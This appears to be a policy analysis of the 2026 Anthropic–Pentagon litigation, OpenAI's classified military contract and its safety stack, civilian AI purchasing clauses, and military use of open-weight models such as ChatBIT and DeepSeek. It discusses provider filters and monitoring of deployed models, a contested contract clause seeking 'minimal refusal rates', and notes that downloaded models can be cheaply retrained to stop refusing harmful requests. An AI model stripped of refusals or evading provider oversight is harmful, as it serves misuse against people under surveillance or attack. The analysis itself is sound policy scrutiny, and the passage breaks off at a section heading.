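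### Retaliation, or a refused contract term

Lin ruled on August 27, 2026, that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in a 2–1 decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

The difference comes partly from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Congress was aiming at covert attacks and that a company openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that description. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The appeals judges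 said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, Section 3252.

The courts also disagreed about how much the absence of a kill switch mattered. Lin thought it showed that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology and that the designation had no reasonable basis. The majority thought it hardly mattered, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training each time it makes a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

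The two courts disagreed on freedom of speech. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for the company's views on AI safety. Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's announcement, which attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in Michael's complaints about the company's statements to the press. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody had called them a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

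The majority's explanation has some support, since Hegseth had threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the term. But the government also told Lin that it would have worried about secret changes to Claude regardless of its rights under the contract. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk, and it is harder to believe that Anthropic's refusal was the only reason for the designation.

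Lin was also much stricter about procedure than the D.C. Circuit. She found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that Hegseth had not explained to Congress what milder measures he had considered. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, had written it instead. The D.C. Circuit held that any lack of advance notice under the 2018 law was harmless, because Anthropic later saw the Pentagon's materials and replied, and Hegseth still refused in June to change his mind. It also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

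Lin struck down the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic. Government lawyers admitted that Hegseth's ban had no legal basis. She also blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban, but stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic can do business with civilian agencies, but the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in the department's systems because the second designation still stands.

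### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, read the word "manipulate" more narrowly. Because the 2018 law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought it covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

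In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also thinks the law was aimed at something narrower. He criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also complained that it received less procedural protection than groups the government accuses of foreign terrorism, which usually get notice and a chance to reply unless the government shows a particular need for speed.

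The court does not appear to have answered by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin on free speech also give the judges reasons to rehear this one. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so the litigation could easily last for years.

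### Who should decide on military uses

The Pentagon's best argument is that armed forces build plans and training around their tools, so they need to know that a tool will work when the law allows its use. A supplier that has insisted on two limits may later add a third. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

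Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming essential to military missions while keeping control over lawful uses of its product. The objection is reasonable, and the proposed telephone calls, if Michael described them accurately, are an example of the problem.

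Anthropic's best argument is that it told the Pentagon in advance about two things its product should not do, offered to leave if the Pentagon disagreed, and never asked to run operations. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that a government that distrusts a supplier can decide not to do business with it. Hegseth had boasted of having many other suppliers.

The Pentagon responds that refusing to buy Claude directly would not be enough, because contractors had built the model into their own products. This is a real difficulty, but Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already include ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

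The Pentagon's argument therefore justifies ending the contract, and perhaps removing Claude from military systems that contractors supply, but not trying to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in unrelated civilian work. Anthropic's argument justifies selling a product for stated uses only. It gets weaker if the company wants Claude to stay in military systems while it grants exceptions one at a time, because the company would then have some of the operational control it says it does not want.

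### Too little control to enforce, enough to count as a risk

Anthropic's contract prohibited two uses that the company could not detect. If an agency had used Claude to search Americans' messages in bulk, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a journalist, a contractor or the agency itself. Lin's order records no violation of either prohibition, but this is weak evidence that the Pentagon respected them, because nobody outside the government and its contractors could have noticed a violation.

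If Anthropic had discovered a breach, it could have complained, gone to court or refused to supply new versions, but the installed copy would have kept working. It was also unclear whether Anthropic could withdraw, because Hegseth had raised the possibility of compelling supply and Trump threatened prosecution if the company failed to help during the phase-out. The UN Guiding Principles treat ending a relationship as the supplier's last resort, but a provider may not be able to count on that option when its customer is its own government.

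A provider could add technical controls, such as training the model to refuse bulk surveillance requests or keeping the ability to suspend the service. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, either could count as manipulating a product to deny its function, and good intentions would be no defence. A monitor that only reports violations to the provider would not deny the customer any function, but the Pentagon might well object to a company reading records of its classified work.

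The ruling allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier over these controls, though it does not prohibit any of them. The majority emphasised that Anthropic had rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. A provider that accepts "any lawful use" and explains its safeguards in advance may never have trouble. But every provider shapes its models through training, so under the majority's definition the secretary could probably make a similar case against any of them. Avoiding exclusion then depends a good deal on staying on friendly terms with him.

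As a compromise, the provider could list in the contract the requests that its model will refuse. The Pentagon could test each version against the list before accepting it, and buy something else if it objected. Refusals that a customer knows about and has tested are closer to a product specification than to sabotage. Henderson's reading of the law would protect a provider that did this, but the majority's might not, because it does not depend on whether the supplier acts openly. The request for a rehearing therefore matters to other providers too.

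Anthropic's lack of control over its deployed model helped it win in California, but it also meant that Anthropic had to rely on the customer's good faith to respect its red lines. The same argument did not help it in Washington, because Anthropic would still train the next model. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the department on February 27. Amodei reportedly called that deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff.

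## OpenAI's classified deployment and the "any lawful use" contracts

The safety layer that Amodei mocked is central to OpenAI's defence of its deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the two sides agreed, argues that a provider protects its red lines better by controlling how the model runs than by relying on a usage policy. OpenAI wrote that other AI companies had reduced their safeguards for national security customers and depended mainly on usage policies.

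That was a fair description of Anthropic's position on the Pentagon's networks. The argument is sound in principle, because a filter can block a request, while a contract only gives the provider grounds to complain after someone has broken it. It is less certain that OpenAI has the controls it describes, or that the Pentagon must accept them when they block something it wants to do.

OpenAI's three red lines prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions, such as in a "social credit" system for rating citizens. None of these covers an unlawful airstrike on a foreign family if a human officer approved it. The contract permits only lawful purposes, so OpenAI could call such a strike a breach, but the Pentagon would be the first to judge whether it was lawful.

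### Hosting, filters and cleared staff

OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon's classified networks only through a cloud, so they run in data centres and not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI says this deployment cannot power a fully autonomous weapon because such a weapon would need a model on board. That claim is too confident, because a weapon with a data link can take instructions from a distant model, although jamming or a slow connection would make it unreliable. An army could also have the cloud model choose the targets and leave the attack to simpler software on the drone.

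Cloud hosting does not by itself give the provider control over its model. Claude ran on a cloud company's computers too, and Anthropic could neither read the prompts nor shut the model down. Who operates the safety stack matters more. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, will run and update the classifiers, and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it will not supply models with their guardrails off. If all this is accurate, OpenAI has much of the control that Anthropic lacked. With the same powers, the provider in the example licence might be able to check in month 6 what the unit in the UN report had asked the model, and to refuse the unit's next request.

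OpenAI does not explain how this works on a network that its ordinary staff cannot enter. Someone with a security clearance has to read what the classifiers flag, and someone has to install the updates. The Pentagon tested each new Claude model before installing it. If it treats new classifiers the same way, it could delay or reject an update that OpenAI considers urgent. It is also unclear whether the classifiers block a forbidden request or only report it. Even an accurate classifier analyses only text, so a request to summarise one man's messages looks the same whether or not the agency has a warrant.

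The cleared staff might be able to supply some of the missing context. OpenAI promised engineers who would work alongside the government, with safety researchers "in the loop". It says the researchers will help improve the systems over time, which sounds more like periodic review than the approval of each action that the phrase often means. Approving each action would be impossible with thousands of users. The engineers would be awkwardly placed as inspectors, because their main job is to make the product useful to the people they would have to report. They may also learn things they cannot legally tell their own managers, a problem that may have arisen at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

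### The wording of the February contract

OpenAI published only extracts from the contract. They allow the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The extracts do not identify whose protocols these are. OpenAI has a contractual basis for blocking a request if the protocols include its own safety stack, but it needs another basis if they are only the Pentagon's procedures.

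The limits that follow are narrower than the red lines. The clause bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control. The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

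The contract narrows the third red line in the same way. It bars the system from taking over high-stakes decisions that already require a human's approval, so the contract would allow the system to make a decision that no rule reserves for a human.

For intelligence work, the contract requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Almost any official surveillance programme has some constraints, so a ban on "unconstrained" monitoring excludes very little. The contract also bars use for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws permit it.

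Repeating the law in a contract can give OpenAI a right it would otherwise lack, as Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* OpenAI generally could not go to court to defend somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights. But if the contract requires the Pentagon to respect those rights, OpenAI can treat a violation as a breach of contract.

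### The amendment on surveillance

OpenAI changed the first wording after three days. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI had helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2 he announced new language, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies.

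The restriction on bought data is probably the most valuable limit in the published text. US agencies have bought records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could turn such records into a profile of almost anyone. A ban on using OpenAI's system this way may go further than existing law.

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, doubts that the amendment is that strong. The amendment begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which could reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She thinks the structure of the deal favours the second reading. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that it could interpret and enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets.

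OpenAI could reasonably reply that the sentence about bought data does not repeat the opening words, and that it would be odd to spell out a prohibition "for the avoidance of doubt" if it prohibited nothing new. But that sentence only explains the one before it, so a government lawyer could argue that the same condition applies to both.

Tillipman's other objection concerns the word "intentionally". An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign network from intercepted messages and receive an answer that includes a detailed profile of an American who wrote to one of the network's members. The analyst did not set out to monitor an American, so unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results, the Pentagon can say that nobody broke it.

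OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement. The assurance does not appear in the contract language that OpenAI quoted, and it may not cover intelligence officers who work at ordinary military commands. Neither version of the contract gives foreigners any protection from surveillance beyond what US law provides.

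### If the law or the policy changes

The table shows where each published limit comes from and what a change in the rules might do to it.

| Published limit | Where it comes from | Likely effect if the government loosens the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | Law and Pentagon policy | The ban shrinks with the rule, unless unpublished terms preserve the old one |
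| No takeover of decisions that require human approval | The same law and policy | The same |
| Testing of autonomous systems before use | The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 | The 2023 requirements may survive, because the contract gives the directive's date |
| Lawful handling of private information | The Constitution, statutes, a presidential order and Pentagon directives | The president or the Pentagon could loosen the order and directives without Congress |
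| No domestic law enforcement beyond what the law allows | The Posse Comitatus Act and other laws | More police work becomes permissible |
| No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | Partly new in March 2026 | Part of the ban may survive, depending on the words "consistent with applicable laws" |

OpenAI disagrees with much of the last column. It says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must follow the current rules even if they later change. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon could not use its models for a new kind of surveillance even if Congress permitted it.

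Tillipman found limited support for this in the published extracts. The best evidence is that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023. But that date appears in the sentence about testing, while the clause on human control refers only to an undated "Department policy". The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" don't support it either, because they are part of the names of laws that Congress has amended many times.

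If a defence secretary rewrote the policy in 2027 to stop requiring human control of a certain drone, OpenAI's model would, on the company's account, still be barred from directing it. A Pentagon lawyer could argue from the published clause that the ban does not apply because the policy no longer requires human control. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle this, but the public cannot tell in whose favour.

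### Purchasing routes and remedies

Companies routinely restrict how the US government uses their products, as Tillipman points out in Washington Technology. Whether a restriction is binding depends on how the government buys the product, what type of contract it signs and what terms the two sides negotiate.

When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the starting point is the seller's standard terms, including its acceptable-use policy. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the seller has to agree and may charge more. An agency that adds an AI feature to its existing office software usually inherits the terms of the older licence. An agency that orders from the government's central purchasing catalogue gets the terms the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiated for everyone. Agencies have the most freedom to demand special terms in a fully negotiated procurement,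 but they tend to avoid that process for AI because it is slow.

The Pentagon used a different type of agreement, called an "other transaction", with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts, so they contain almost no default terms. The Pentagon and the provider can therefore negotiate whether the provider may prohibit specific uses or must allow any lawful use.

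In March, Tillipman complained that OpenAI had not revealed which kind of agreement it had signed for classified networks. Papers released since then show that the February 27 document amends the previous summer's prototype deal, which was an other transaction. The classified agreement is therefore probably one too.

This affects what OpenAI could do about a breach. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute with the government must usually keep working and pursue its claim later, normally for money. Tillipman notes that this procedure does not automatically apply to other transactions, where the remedies are whatever the parties negotiated. Money would be a poor remedy in any case. If the Pentagon used a model to spy on Americans, OpenAI would struggle to show a financial loss, and the people under surveillance are not parties to the contract.

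OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon violated it. The company has not published the conditions for termination, such as how much notice it must give or whether the Pentagon gets time to correct the breach. OpenAI could also terminate only after the forbidden use had occurred, and the government may not accept the termination. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, officials were prepared to use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

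Tillipman thinks the debate over what companies may forbid has distracted people from the larger problem of how few protections the government secures for itself. Fast commercial purchasing makes it hard for an agency to obtain audit rights, get adequate information about how a system works, protect its data, or avoid depending on one supplier. She thinks punishing Anthropic made this worse because companies that are afraid to negotiate will not object to inadequate terms.

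Tillipman is right that an army that cannot examine a model's failures will struggle to judge whether to trust it with targeting. But the audit rights she has in mind let the customer inspect the supplier. OpenAI and others outside the government would still not learn what a command had done with the model. To find out, they would need a right to inspect the customer, which governments are much less likely to grant. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should decide questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting, because a contract binds only the parties who sign it.

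### Whether the safety stack can override a lawful request

Tillipman thinks OpenAI's filters may be the most meaningful protection in the deal because they can in principle stop a request before any harm occurs. But if the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, a filter that blocks a lawful request conflicts with that permission, and the published text does not resolve the conflict.

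Hegseth's January memorandum suggests how the Pentagon would answer. In it, he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that could cover filters as well as contract terms. Altman was not much firmer when he spoke to employees. He hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

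On that account, the filters depend on OpenAI's models being better than the alternatives. OpenAI's legal position may also be weaker than its post implies, because a filter it can update at will seems closer to the D.C. Circuit's idea of manipulating a product than Anthropic's training was. The Pentagon knew about OpenAI's filters when it signed, which would help OpenAI, but it had also known about Anthropic's two restrictions before it objected to them.

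### The contract papers released in September 2026

More than 400 pages of contract documents became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. They cover the July 2025 deals with all four providers and some later amendments. The government heavily redacted many of the documents, including the descriptions of products it later added to the deals.

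The companies agreed to provide expertise as well as models. Their engineers and policy experts were to join the Pentagon in "tabletop exercises", which simulate real situations, brief it on what their newest models could do, and comment on its AI strategy. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on deploying it responsibly. All four agreements describe refining models step by step for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

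The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that this creates a conflict of interest and said independent assessments would serve the public better. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, so their forecasts could be useful to the Pentagon, but they are a poor substitute for testing by someone who does not profit from the sale.

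Under the amendment of February 27, OpenAI's cleared engineers help government employees install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. This role supports OpenAI's statement that its people would be close to the work. It also weakens any later claim, for example in a complicity case, that OpenAI sold a general-purpose product and knew nothing of its use.

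### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released papers, an updated contract numbered P00003, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that are designed for national security work and "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that both sides signed a separate document on February 6 that records OpenAI's agreement to a version of P00003.

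OpenAI says it never agreed to this language. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's account of the document changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. When it asked about P00003, a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one but gave no date. The government does not appear to have released it by early December 2026.

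The phrase is probably absent from the executed contract, because both parties now give the same account and a records office could easily send out the wrong file. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses, though it quoted the denials in full. The final contract may still express the same idea in other words. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but the government redacted all of the section's text.

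On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. That is not sinister in itself, because a model that declined to help prioritise targets for airstrikes, as the consumer version of ChatGPT did when The Intercept asked, would be useless to a military planner. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. It could also have meant a model that answers lawful military questions but still refuses to cross OpenAI's red lines. The difference matters because if the model is trained to refuse very little, the filters become the main technical protection.

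### The May 2026 agreements

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, partly to calm the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon planned a working group with AI developers and cloud companies. By May 1 it had agreements for classified networks with OpenAI and the seven other companies that Senator Warren listed in her letter.

The public knows little about the terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", so it is unclear whether any of the other seven companies runs its own safety stack or has a right to suspend the service. Some of the eight develop models and others mainly supply computers, so the same phrase may cover very different degrees of control. The Intercept found a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment but none in the documents from Google and xAI. However, the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's contracts for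 classified networks, so the missing section is weak evidence of what they agreed to.

Having several suppliers makes every provider's filter less effective, including OpenAI's. If OpenAI's system blocks a request, an officer may be able to send it to another company's model on the same network, and then the block would not protect the person at risk.

### The civilian purchasing clause

In March 2026 the government proposed a standard for civilian agencies that was close to the Pentagon's. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause, would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the provider's "discretionary policies".

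The draft added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A provider might therefore have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept the refusals trained into the model. Losing such a filter would have weakened the control that OpenAI relies on most.

GSA removed both provisions from its second draft in June, after strong criticism from industry. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and only commercially available features. Neither March provision appears to have returned in the final version, which GSA announced on September 28.

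The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. It is a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from the normal regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a public comment period would follow but that GSA had not set dates. The clause applies to GSA's contracts, not to the Pentagon's separate agreements with AI companies.

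A civilian agency's contract can still override a provider's policy. The GSA's AI contract clause takes precedence over any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government can also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), called the final text a significant improvement but said an official could still try to use it to coerce a vendor.

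The clause may also make it harder for providers to notice misuse. It protects "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how an agency works or support a conclusion about its nonpublic activities. Tillipman, who had suggested a similar test, welcomed the definition because it clarifies which information is sensitive. But Microsoft used this kind of information to work out what an Israeli military unit was doing. A provider that wants to review such records for signs of abuse should get permission in the contract.

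### What outsiders can and cannot verify

OpenAI's published contract language is narrower than its red lines. The released papers also confirm that OpenAI agreed to place engineers with the military, and that the February amendment has a section on oversight. The government redacted that whole section, so the section could describe either OpenAI's monitoring of the Pentagon or the Pentagon's monitoring of OpenAI.

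The public cannot check whether the safety stack runs on the classified network as described, who reads its alerts, or whether it has ever blocked anything. If OpenAI never reports a violation, the Pentagon may have kept to the terms, the filters may have missed a breach, or secrecy rules may have prevented OpenAI from disclosing one.

The evidence that Anthropic lacks control is stronger than the evidence that OpenAI has it. Anthropic made its statements under oath, and the Pentagon failed to rebut them in court. OpenAI made its claims in a blog post, and its customer has little reason to dispute them publicly.

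OpenAI could publish the contract clause, if there is one, that decides whether its safety stack or the Pentagon's right to any lawful use prevails when the two conflict. Publishing it would not reveal any military operation.

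## Models with downloadable weights in military hands

A company that publishes its model's weights cannot impose filters like OpenAI's on copies that other people run. Meta tried, through a licence term, to stop armies from using its Llama models, and the results are better documented than for any other open-weight model.

### ChatBIT

In a paper dated June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on an early version of Llama. Some of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on the paper for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

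The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a Llama model of 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information for operational decisions. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether ChatBIT had entered service. They planned to explore its use in strategic planning and command decisions.

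Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) used to train most large models. But fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch because it builds on what the model has already learned, so if ChatBIT worked well, much of its ability came from Meta's model.

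Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at a state aircraft maker with ties to the PLA used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing" inside China.

Llama's terms prohibited all of the military work, since they banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", among other things. Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and that it took measures to prevent misuse.

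The ChatBIT project became public because its researchers published a paper on it, which reporters read about five months later. Published papers are a skewed sample of military use. They show what research institutes test and are willing to discuss, and that work may never reach a soldier. A military unit that runs Llama on a secret network has no reason to publish.

### Meta's permission for American and allied forces

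On November 4, 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and more than a dozen companies that work with them, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) noted that Meta's acceptable-use policy still forbade military use. The change was therefore an exception for selected users. Meta later extended the exception to allied governments, including Britain's, and in September 2025 added France, Germany, Japan and NATO institutions, among others.

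Meta had probably planned the announcement earlier, although its timing makes it look like a response to ChatBIT. Lockheed Martin (2024) said the same day that its engineers had already built Llama into a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, explained the policy in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). Some of his examples were mundane, such as summarising aircraft maintenance documents. But he also wrote that Scale AI, a US data company, was fine-tuning Llama for missions such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. The ChatBIT researchers hoped to do something similar, so whether Meta's ban applied now depended mainly on which country's military wanted to use Llama.

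A company may reasonably choose its customers this way, as governments do when they license arms exports. Clegg went further and wrote that countries using AI for national security are responsible for deploying it ethically and lawfully. They are, but the company has a separate responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles. Meta knew who these partners were and could have asked them to keep logs or report serious incidents in exchange for permission. Clegg mentioned no such conditions in his statement.

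### What a licence can do after a download

Meta can terminate a user's Llama 2 licence if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. To enforce this against the ChatBIT researchers, Meta would have had to sue, and the licence requires disputes to be heard in California courts. A PLA institute would probably claim the immunity that foreign states have in American courts. Even if Meta won, it would struggle to enforce the judgment in China or to prove a financial loss on a model it gives away.

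Someone who gets the file from a third party may never have accepted the licence. Meta could then try to rely on copyright, but it is not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. This problem arose with the first Llama, which Meta shared only with researchers in early 2023. Somebody leaked it within a week, according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026).

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the provider cannot check usage logs, close an account or recall the file. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on the sharing site Hugging Face alone. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, notes that people can rename an adapted model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. It says these copies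 are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

Users can retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so training it to refuse them does not solve the problem. The committees estimate that retraining a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu in this way costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

The licence has some effect on users who fear a lawsuit. A large American contractor has lawyers who read licences and would probably rather get Meta's permission than risk a dispute. So the ban works better on companies that a US court can reach than on the foreign armies it was presumably meant to exclude.

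### Licence terms in the United States, China and Europe

Most other large developers do not try to exclude armies. The table compares the terms of some prominent open-weight releases from 2025.

| Model | Developer's country | Licence | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | United States | Meta's own | Forbidden, with exceptions for approved governments and contractors |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | United States | Apache 2.0 | No ban; a short usage policy requires users to obey the law |
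| DeepSeek R1 | China | MIT | No ban |
| Qwen3 | China | Apache 2.0 | No ban |
| Kimi K2 | China | MIT with a branding condition for very large commercial users | No ban |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | Apache 2.0 | No ban |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that allow almost anything as long as the user keeps certain notices. They give an army even more freedom than the Pentagon's "any lawful use" contracts. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's hosted model illegally, OpenAI could at least claim a breach of contract. An army that used DeepSeek R1 to plan a massacre would violate the law of war, but DeepSeek could not claim a breach because R1's MIT licence does not require lawful use.

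The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". The company dropped such limits when it adopted the MIT licence for R1 a month later.

Supporters of open-source software generally object in principle to limits on its use. OpenUK, which represents Britain's open technology sector, argues that anyone may use open-source work for any lawful purpose, and that adding geopolitical restrictions to a licence would be "open washing", a false claim of openness. This argument is partly about what can be called open source. Meta could answer it by not calling Llama open source, but would still have to decide whether to let armies use the model.

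Newer Chinese licences have added some restrictions, but for commercial reasons. According to the House committees, some large commercial users now have to negotiate separate agreements. This requirement could give a developer some influence over a big contractor, but it would not help the developer find out what an army does on a closed network.

### Documented military use in 2025 and 2026

IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the most detailed recent evidence, a set of Chinese military purchasing notices collected by the House committees. In a January 2026 notice, the military sought servers on which developers could work with Qwen and DeepSeek, as part of an "intelligent command information system". A May project to develop software and AI agents required four Chinese model families to run entirely on an internal network without internet access.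 In a July 2 notice, the military sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and make clinical decisions.

On July 10, the military specified that a cyber range, where staff practise on computer systems, should use DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These notices are better evidence than the ChatBIT paper because they show what the military wanted to buy, not only what its researchers had tried. They do not prove that suppliers delivered the systems or that the systems worked. The committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, described DeepSeek in a letter as "now integrated" into PLA systems. That may be true, but the notices do not establish it. He also wants tighter limits on Chinese AI, so he has reason to stress its military uses.

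Outside China, the known uses tend to involve an agreement with the developer. The Pentagon's 2026 deals for classified networks include Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, and TechSpot interprets their inclusion as a push toward open models. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, although it could have downloaded several of the company's models for free. Armies apparently still want a supplier's support, and a developer that provides it can ask questions and set conditions, as the provider in the example licence could when the ministry in that example requested fine-tuning.

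### How open weights weaken other providers' limits

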